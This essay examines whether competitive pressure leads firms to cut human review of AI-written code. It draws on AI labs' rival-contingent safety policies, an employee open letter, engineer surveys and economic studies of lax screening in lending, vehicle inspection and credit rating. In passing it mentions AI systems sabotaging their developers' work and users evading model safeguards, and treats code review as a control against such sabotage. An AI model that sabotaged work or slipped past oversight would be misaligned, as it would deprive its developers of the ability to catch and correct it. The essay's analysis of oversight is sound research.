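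How long the restored review lasts can also indicate why a firm restored it. A firm responding to errors should keep reviewing until it has good evidence that they have become rarer, while one responding to publicity may stop when coverage fades. The strength of the evidence depends on how many items are checked, not how many weeks pass. Anthropic found breaches in about one in 23,500 of its test runs, so it would need about 70,000 runs without a breach to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. OpenAI reports no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access to its long-horizon model, but this is hard to interpret without the number of sessions.

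No company in these cases has published its error rates both when it reduced human review and when it restored that review. A company could make the test possible by publishing a rule in advance for when it will restore or drop review. For example, it could commit to restoring human approval for all low-risk changes if a monthly audit found one serious error, and to dropping it again only after ten clean audits in a row. An outside auditor could then check whether the company kept to the rule when a rival was about to release a competing product.

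## Reasons that firms and engineers give

Companies have published little about the error rates behind their review decisions. They have written a good deal about their rivals, and two leading AI developers have made some of their safety commitments depend on what rivals do.

### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise did not depend on what other developers did, and in 2024 Anthropic still described it as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

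Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It blames a collective action problem, in which every developer would be better off if all were careful but each expects to lose by being careful alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

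An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in different competitive situations. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the rivals' safety, and delay if necessary |
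| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A rival is close behind and has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The appendix does not include the last row, which follows from what the other three leave out. Competitive pressure would be strongest in this case. In the formal model, a firm is careful only if its rival is when being the only one to review would put it at an especially large disadvantage. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

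This is unusually direct evidence that a developer weakened a safety promise because of its rivals. Anthropic did not claim that its models had become safe enough to make the promise unnecessary. But it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for pressure it expected. It has since paused some of its work despite weakening the promise.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has contained a similar clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. If two firms both kept to this last condition, they could not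 keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because neither could go below the other.

A commitment that depends on what rivals do can also favour caution. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, in which the company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did.

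These policies are only a partial guide to code review, because a rival's carelessness can make a safeguard less useful as well as more of a competitive disadvantage. If another company's model will already help anyone build a weapon, OpenAI prevents less harm by making its own model refuse. That would be a reason to relax the safeguard even for a company that didn't care about market share. But a bug in one firm's product does just as much damage when a rival's product is full of bugs, so only the fear of falling behind applies to code review.

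In Version 3.0, Anthropic lists code review among several measures that could stop AI systems from sabotaging their developer's work. It expects to follow its own recommendations on sabotage whatever other companies do, though it does not guarantee this. It does not say that competition might force it to do less in this area, which is the one closest to human review.

### Requests for a limit on everyone

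On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control its pace. They did not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

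akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the first day, when it had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They were still a small minority of staff. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's.

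Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. OpenAI was more cautious, writing that AI development may become so fast "at some point in the future" that the world will need to pace it. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee, wrote more bluntly that competitive pressure rewards whoever will "move fastest and accept the most risk", and his colleague Leo Gao wrote that nobody is willing to stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this problem a prisoner's dilemma.

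Amodei returned to the subject in September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

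If a firm wants to slow down only if its rivals do, that is evidence of competitive pressure. A firm that thought moving fast was safe would have no reason to want a limit on anyone, and one that thought it was dangerous could slow down by itself if it had no rivals. This is the reasoning behind the agreement test, which is whether rivals would accept a rule that bound them all. Zuckerberg's answer suggests that at least one large developer might refuse, though a company that is behind could oppose a limit just because it wants to catch up. Trump's opposition affects whether firms can get a binding limit, but it isn't evidence about whether they want one.

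The letter is a weak version of that test, because a company gives up much less by supporting research into a limit than by obeying one. Firms may also want a limit for reasons other than safety. A leading company could use one to keep its lead. A company that already faces restrictions has an interest in extending them to its competitors, and Fortune (2026) reports that US export controls had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials' concerns had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. An appeal to the government also doesn't show that the companies could never agree among themselves, since competition law may prevent them from trying. One signatory, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, mentions antitrust problems.

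The letter is also about the pace of AI research, not code review. A government could slow research by limiting computing power without changing how companies review code, and a company with enough reviewers could read every change and still race. The two issues are connected where human review is one of the steps that slow automated research. The signatories list stronger oversight among the things that extra time would allow, and Wolfe worries that faster research will outpace "meaningful human oversight". Competition is therefore a plausible threat to review inside AI companies, but the letter does much less to explain why a maker of business software would stop reading its pull requests.

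Anthropic's explanations differ in the same way. The company cited rivals when it gave up its promise to pause, but the Claude Code team cited the performance of its automated reviewer when it reduced human review of its code. Both explanations may be true, but they are also convenient, because blaming rivals makes a broken promise look less like a choice and praising automated review helps Anthropic sell it.

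### What 3,100 documents blame

Engineers have less reason than executives to defend company policy. Agarwal and colleagues used engineers' online writing to build a theory of how AI is changing code review. They collected 38,709 documents, mostly Reddit threads but also blog posts and articles, and used an AI model to select those about code review. From these, they took a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Three AI annotators labelled the main ideas in each document and attached a quotation to every label. One was told to read neutrally, one to look for harm to review and one to look for benefits. The researchers used the results to build by hand a causal model with 26 factors and 67 relationships.

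In their model, the main cause is that coding agents produce more code than people can review. Reviewers read less closely and lose the motivation to do the job well, so they catch fewer errors. One engineer writes that a colleague with 200 AI-written pull requests to check in a few weeks is "skimming, not reading". Reviewers also have nobody to ask why the code is the way it is, which makes each review slower and less effective.

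In Agarwal and colleagues' model, reviewers trust AI-written code mostly because of how it looks. It tends to look clean and professional, so they read it less carefully. Sceptical reviewers read more closely, especially if they have noticed that the AI's output varies from one attempt to the next. Under the reliability explanation, reviewers relax because the code contains fewer errors, but Agarwal and colleagues do not include a falling error rate among the causes they describe.

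Competition between firms is not one of them either, and the study gives no count of how many documents mention competition or trust. But the method would probably have missed competition even if it mattered. The AIs that labelled the documents were told to ignore material unrelated to code review, so a complaint about a rival's launch date might have received no label. The study's model also treats the volume of AI-written code as an external factor. But a firm chooses how much code its agents write, and if it chose a high volume to keep up with a competitor, competition would be an indirect cause of the decline in review.

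Agarwal and colleagues present the model as a theory to test, and they acknowledge that early adopters and vendors write more than their share of such documents. AI may also have written some of the documents. The researchers have made their labels and quotations public, so anyone who wants a count could start by searching them for mentions of competitors, deadlines and managers.

Their separate study of public projects shows what people do as well as what they write. Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, the share of agent-written changes that no human reviewed was 69% for tests, 41% for reorganised code and 25% for bug fixes. The researchers suggest that projects decide what to review by how risky it seems. That fits the reliability explanation better than the competitive one, because bug fixes are often urgent and a firm in a hurry might merge them without review. However,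 many public projects have no paying customers to lose, so we would not expect competition to affect them much anyway.

### A survey of engineers and their managers

LeadDev, a publisher for software-engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and leaders in the US and Europe, and 325 finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said that each developer now opens at least 25% more pull requests than before AI coding tools, and 67% said that pull requests have become larger.

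Among respondents, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, while 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Many organisations presumably do both. The human reviews may be shallow, since 58% said they understand a change's intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

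Only 22% said their organisations track escaped defects (errors that reach users), which may be the most useful figure for our question. A firm that doesn't track them might be right that AI has become reliable enough to review less, but it has little basis for saying so. And 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer attention, which makes it harder to cut review only where the AI is reliable.

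These answers fit overload best, but overload is also the problem the sponsor's product is meant to solve. None of the answers Kerner reports is about rivals, so we cannot tell from them whether competition created the extra work.

CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. CodeRabbit tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for review have to send their changes to a human reviewer until their record improves. This policy resembles the switching rules that factories use. However, this is a vendor's description of its own practice, and it includes no figures on how often engineers have been put back under mandatory review.

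### How much a stated reason is worth

Engineers know when they have too much to review, but they may not know why. If a rival announces a launch, an executive might bring a deadline forward, and a manager might then tell the team to have the feature ready by Friday. An engineer who skips a review that week could honestly blame the workload, even though the rival's launch led to it. Darren Meyer, a researcher at Checkmarx, told IT Brew that pressure to ship from the market, management and investors was reducing human review. Of these three sources, only the market is clearly competition, and most engineers feel its pressure through management.

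An engineer's silence about competition is therefore weak evidence that it is absent. Suppose 10% of engineers would mention rivals if competition had caused the cut in review, and 3% would mention them even if it hadn't. Hearing an engineer mention rivals would then multiply the odds that competition was the cause by about 3.3, while hearing no mention would reduce those odds by only 7%. The 10% and 3% are invented, but the imbalance will be similar whenever few engineers can see what caused their deadlines.

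Executives know more than engineers about the firm as a whole, but have more reason to distort the truth. Their statements are most convincing when they go against the speaker's interest, such as a vendor's admission that its automated reviewer misses errors. Private records from before a decision would be better evidence still, because people write fewer excuses before anyone has complained.

The developers' policies may eventually produce evidence of this kind. Anthropic has promised that if it justifies going ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models are risky too, it will publish how its safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. OpenAI has promised to announce any relaxation it makes under its own clause, but neither promise covers ordinary code review.

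Surveys could ask managers about a recent decision to drop a human check, instead of about review in general. The questions could cover what the error rate was at the time, whether a rival's release had changed the deadline, and whether the team would restore the check if its closest competitor did. Asking the team's engineers separately would show how often the two accounts agree.

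## Comparing markets with more and less competition

Surveys depend on people knowing why their firm cut review, and many don't. Comparing markets avoids this problem. Researchers look for firms that check items of the same quality but face different numbers of rivals, and compare how strictly they check them. Suppose AI-written code has a 3% error rate at two groups of firms. If the group with more close competitors reviews much less of it, better reliability can't explain the difference.

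Economists have used versions of this design to study mortgages, vehicle inspections and credit ratings. In each of these markets, a high pass rate could mean that the checks are lax or that the loans, vehicles or securities are good.

### Better borrowers or laxer lenders?

Subprime lending, which serves Americans with poor or short credit histories, almost tripled between 2000 and 2006, to $600 billion a year. Where it grew fastest, lenders also became less likely to turn applicants down. Applicants may have become safer, since rising house prices gave them more valuable collateral, or lenders may have relaxed their standards to keep business.

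In *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009) used more than 50 million mortgage applications to compare each of 387 metropolitan areas with itself over time. They removed changes that affected the whole country in a given year and adjusted for local incomes, unemployment, house prices and the number of applications.

Subprime lenders turned down about half of applications on average. When the number of lenders in an area rose by one standard deviation, the denial rate fell by about three percentage points. Established lenders also responded to newcomers. Their denial rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower for every extra 10 points of subprime applications that went to lenders new to the area. Newcomers did not seem to pick areas where denial rates were already high, which makes reverse causation less likely.

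Dell'Ariccia and colleagues then tested whether better applicants could explain the result. They used applications from 2000 to estimate how income, loan size and other characteristics affected the chance of denial, and applied the same formula to later applicants. If the formula predicts that lenders will deny 48% of an area's applicants in 2005 and they actually deny 42%, the six-point difference must come from a change in the lenders' standards or from something the formula leaves out. Among subprime lenders, this unexplained drop was larger in areas where the total number of mortgage lenders had grown more. A software firm could do the same with its own records by estimating how many of this year's code changes it would have sent to a person under its 2024 review habits.

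The formula left out credit scores, an important factor, because the data didn't include them. The loans' later performance is therefore useful evidence. Serious payment delays rose most in the areas where applications had grown fastest, which is hard to explain if those areas had simply attracted safer borrowers. But this evidence concerns the lending boom in general, and competition was only one part of it.

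The evidence on competition is also less robust than the evidence on the boom. When one check used migration between areas to isolate the demand for loans, the number of lenders no longer had a statistically significant effect. Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012) emphasized growing demand for credit when they published the study in a journal.

One theory explains why growth alone might weaken screening. A lender has to worry that an applicant has come to it because a better-informed lender rejected them. In a boom, more applicants are new to the market, so the average applicant is safer and a lender may save money by approving everyone. Its loans as a whole can still become riskier, because it no longer rejects the bad applicants. Better average quality can therefore lead lenders to check less and let more failures through, even if no lender is copying another.

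Among prime lenders, whose borrowers have better credit histories, the number of competitors had no clear effect on denial rates. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues suggest this is because any lender could look up a prime borrower's record. If they are right, competition should do less harm to AI review where firms have good evidence about which outputs are likely to be wrong.

### Loans on either side of a cutoff

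A denial rate does not measure how carefully lenders checked applicants. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008) tried to detect careless checking from its results. They studied securitization, in which lenders sell their loans to investors in large bundles. A lender that expects to sell a loan has less reason to investigate the borrower, because it will not bear the loss if the borrower defaults.

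Investors were more willing to buy loans to people with a credit score of at least 620. Someone who scores 621 is almost exactly as risky as someone who scores 619, but a lender could sell the first loan much more easily. Among loans with little paperwork on the borrower's finances, investors bought more than twice as many just above the cutoff as just below it. The loans above the cutoff should have been very slightly safer, but their default rate within two years was roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher, compared with an average of 5%.

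Two further results supported the explanation. Sales of loans with full paperwork jumped similarly at a score of 600, but defaults on them did not jump significantly, perhaps because the paperwork left less for a careful lender to discover. When New Jersey and Georgia passed laws against predatory lending that affected how easily lenders could sell loans, the gap at 620 shrank, and it returned after the states repealed the laws.

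Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that lenders screened differently at the cutoff but dispute the reason. They trace the cutoff to guidelines that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large government-sponsored mortgage companies, wrote for lenders. The journal version of *Securitization and moral hazard* adds that lenders changed their screening at such cutoffs even where the chance of selling the loan stayed the same. According to Bubb and Kaufman (2011), Keys and colleagues objected that this analysis mixed loans sold to private investors with loans sold to the two companies. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, added loans that banks had kept and still found that securitization affected screening of subprime loans with little paperwork.

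None of this work tested competition, but the method could help to measure the value of human review of AI. Suppose a firm's classifier gives every code change a risk score and sends changes that score above 30 to a human reviewer. Changes that score 29 and 31 carry nearly the same risk, so if those at 29 fail far more often after release, human review was catching many problems. The firm would not have to randomise which changes get reviewed, but it would learn only about changes near the cutoff. The comparison also would not show why the firm set the cutoff at 30. A manager may have chosen that number because of error rates or because a rival was shipping faster, and the gap in failures would look the same in either case.

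### Garages that pass polluting cars

New York licenses private garages to test cars for excess emissions and fixes the price of a test. A garage can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can attract them by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010. After adjustment for each car's make, model, age, mileage and area, each extra garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only about 7% of cars failed, so this is roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

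Some garages test only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a police department, so they have no customers to lose. The estimates imply that their pass rates were about 0.8 points lower for each additional garage nearby. Competition can't easily explain that difference, so areas with more garages probably differed in other ways too.

A difference in the testing rules for older and newer cars gives stronger evidence. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the memory of the car's computer, but this also resets the car's record of which self-checks it has completed. Cars built from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two self-checks incomplete, while newer cars were allowed only one, which made it harder to hide a fault this way. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. If drivers in competitive areas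 just had cleaner cars, we would expect the pass rate of the newer cars to rise with competition too.

The effect was much larger in Chile, where the government decides how many inspection stations may operate in each area. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to follow the same vehicles and stations as new competitors arrived. A new competitor raised the overall pass rate at existing stations by nearly 10 percentage points. For the emissions test alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected about half as many polluting cars.

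The change was greatest where a station had previously had no competitor. Barahona and colleagues think the effect in New York was so small because most garages there already had rivals, and one more made little difference. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, where stations also have several rivals, they found almost no effect despite other evidence of cheating. A comparison of software firms with five and six competitors could miss an effect for the same reason. To find out how competition affects review, researchers would need to include some firms with no close competitor.

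Pass rates in Chile also began to rise at least six months before the new station opened. Existing stations knew of the competitor about a year in advance, and may have wanted to become known for easy passes before it arrived. A study of AI review that used the months before a rival's launch as its baseline could therefore miss part of the effect of competition.

Air pollution rose by about 20% after a competitor arrived and checks became looser, but Barahona and colleagues found no effect on road accidents. They suggest that drivers may learn about a mechanical problem even if the car passes inspection, and then repair it or drive more carefully. Polluting cars mostly harm other people, so their owners have less reason to fix them.

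### When competition improves checking

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the companies they rate usually pay them. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, long dominated the business. A smaller rival, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, and it grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses these differences to study how Moody's and Standard & Poor's responded.

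Where Fitch gained more business, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, when Fitch had a small share of an industry, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. When Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Companies' accounts predicted default just as well in industries where Fitch grew, so the decline doesn't seem to be because default was harder to predict there. Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency has less reason to protect its reputation when competition reduces the profits it can expect later.

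Competition had the opposite effect in a closely related market, ratings of insurance companies. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2008), which found that these ratings became more informative after Standard & Poor's entered a market where A.M. Best had been the only agency. Becker and Milbourn also cite evidence that competition improves the work of analysts who recommend shares. The investors who use these analysts' advice pay them indirectly, and the analysts' predictions prove right or wrong fairly soon.

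The effect of competition can also depend on which rival gains market share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. It found that the two older agencies gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share and lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained market share.

Most software buyers, unlike drivers at an emissions test, don't want a lenient check. If a faulty change makes a product crash repeatedly, customers will notice and may leave, so competition could make its maker review more. But a security flaw may stay hidden for years, and a thief may then use it to steal the data of people who never chose the product. We should therefore expect competition to weaken review most for errors that come to light late or hurt someone other than the customer. Researchers could test this by comparing how often these errors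 and errors that quickly affect customers get past review at the same firms.

### What a comparison of AI users would need

The studies by He and colleagues, Bodkin and colleagues, and Chen and Stratton did not compare firms that faced different amounts of competition. A study that did so would need monthly records from many firms, showing review coverage, the error rate before review on tasks of similar difficulty, the number of changes awaiting review, the number of reviewers and the AI model each team was using. It would also need the dates of rivals' releases and some measure of how easily customers can switch.

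One natural comparison is between internal tools and products that face rivals. A firm may use the same model and engineers for both, but its staff can't switch to a rival when an internal tool is late. Mistakes in internal tools usually do less harm, so the firm might sensibly review them less from the start. Anthropic's Claude Code team, for example, counts internal features as low-risk. The useful measure is therefore how much review of each changes when a rival speeds up. If review coverage falls from 90% to 70% for products and from 80% to 75% for internal tools, competition might explain the extra 15-point fall for products. That estimate would be too low if the firm moved reviewers from internal tools to products.

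Comparing regulated with unregulated uses is harder because, where the law requires a person to check a decision, coverage stays near 100% whether or not AI has improved. Coverage there mainly reflects compliance with the law, but the required reviews still produce a record of errors. Suppose a bank uses one AI system to draft both loan decisions, which a person must check, and replies to complaints, which nobody has to check. If reviewers keep finding errors in 4% of the loan decisions, and tests with seeded errors show they are still paying attention, the bank can't easily claim that the system has become too reliable to need review. This argument depends on the two tasks being similar, and replying to complaints may well be easier.

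Researchers could also compare a firm's coverage in the months before and after a rival's launch. Suppose it falls from 85% to 75%, while coverage at firms that use the same AI but sell in other markets falls from 85% to 82%. The launch may then account for seven of the ten points. Firms often hear about launches early, as the Chilean stations did, so the first measurement should come well before the launch. The effect would be easier to isolate if no firm had expected the launch.

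### When rivals adopt the same model

The biggest problem with these comparisons is that rivals often buy the same AI model and receive improvements at the same time. Suppose two competing firms have customers who don't mind waiting, and both use a model with a 3% error rate. In March, the developer releases a version with a 1% error rate. One firm stops human review in April and the other in May. At 1%, each would have stopped even without a rival, but the timing makes it look as if the second firm copied the first.

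Comparing firms that have many rivals with firms that have few solves part of this problem. An improvement that reaches every firm at once should reduce review in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's change from the other's. But firms with many rivals may install a new model sooner, and their error rates would then fall first. A better model can also increase the pressure to skip review, as in the earlier Amdahl's law example. Competition would then make review fall further in competitive markets, even though a better model triggered the drop.

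Staggered access could separate the two causes. Firms sometimes get a new model at different times because of early-access programmes, slow security approvals or rules about where it may be sold. Researchers could then observe firms that still use the old model while a rival has the new one. He et al. used a similar difference in timing between developers at one company, but those developers all faced the same rivals. The invented figures below show the share of code changes that a person reviews.

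| | Rival uses the old model | Rival uses the new model |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses the old model** | 90% | 80% |
| **Firm uses the new model** | 75% | 60% |

In the top row, the firm's own AI has not improved, so the ten-point fall is a response to the rival. In the left column, the rival has not changed, and coverage falls by 15 points when the firm gets the new model. Some of that fall might come from overload, since a new model may also write more code, so the study would need to record how many changes each reviewer receives. When both firms have the new model, coverage is 30 points lower than at the start, five points more than the two separate falls combined. We would expect this if some firms cut review only when their AI is good enough and a rival is fast enough.

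Firms that get a model early are unlikely to be typical, because a developer might choose its largest customers or those it trusts to use the model carefully. To avoid this, the developer could put interested firms on a waiting list and randomise the order. Researchers would then compare firms still waiting whose closest rival had received the model with those whose closest rival had not. If changes in review coverage had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across firms, 100 firms in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six points. Firms that expected the model soon might cut review early, so the wait would have to be long enough for them to keep working normally.

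Losing access to a model could also be informative, as when US export controls made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks. If a firm had to go back to a less reliable model while its rivals kept using models from other developers, its error rate would rise but the competition would not ease. If the firm quickly brought back human review, that would be evidence that it was responding to errors. Continued low review would be harder to interpret, because the firm may not have time in a few weeks to notice the extra errors and find people to check for them.
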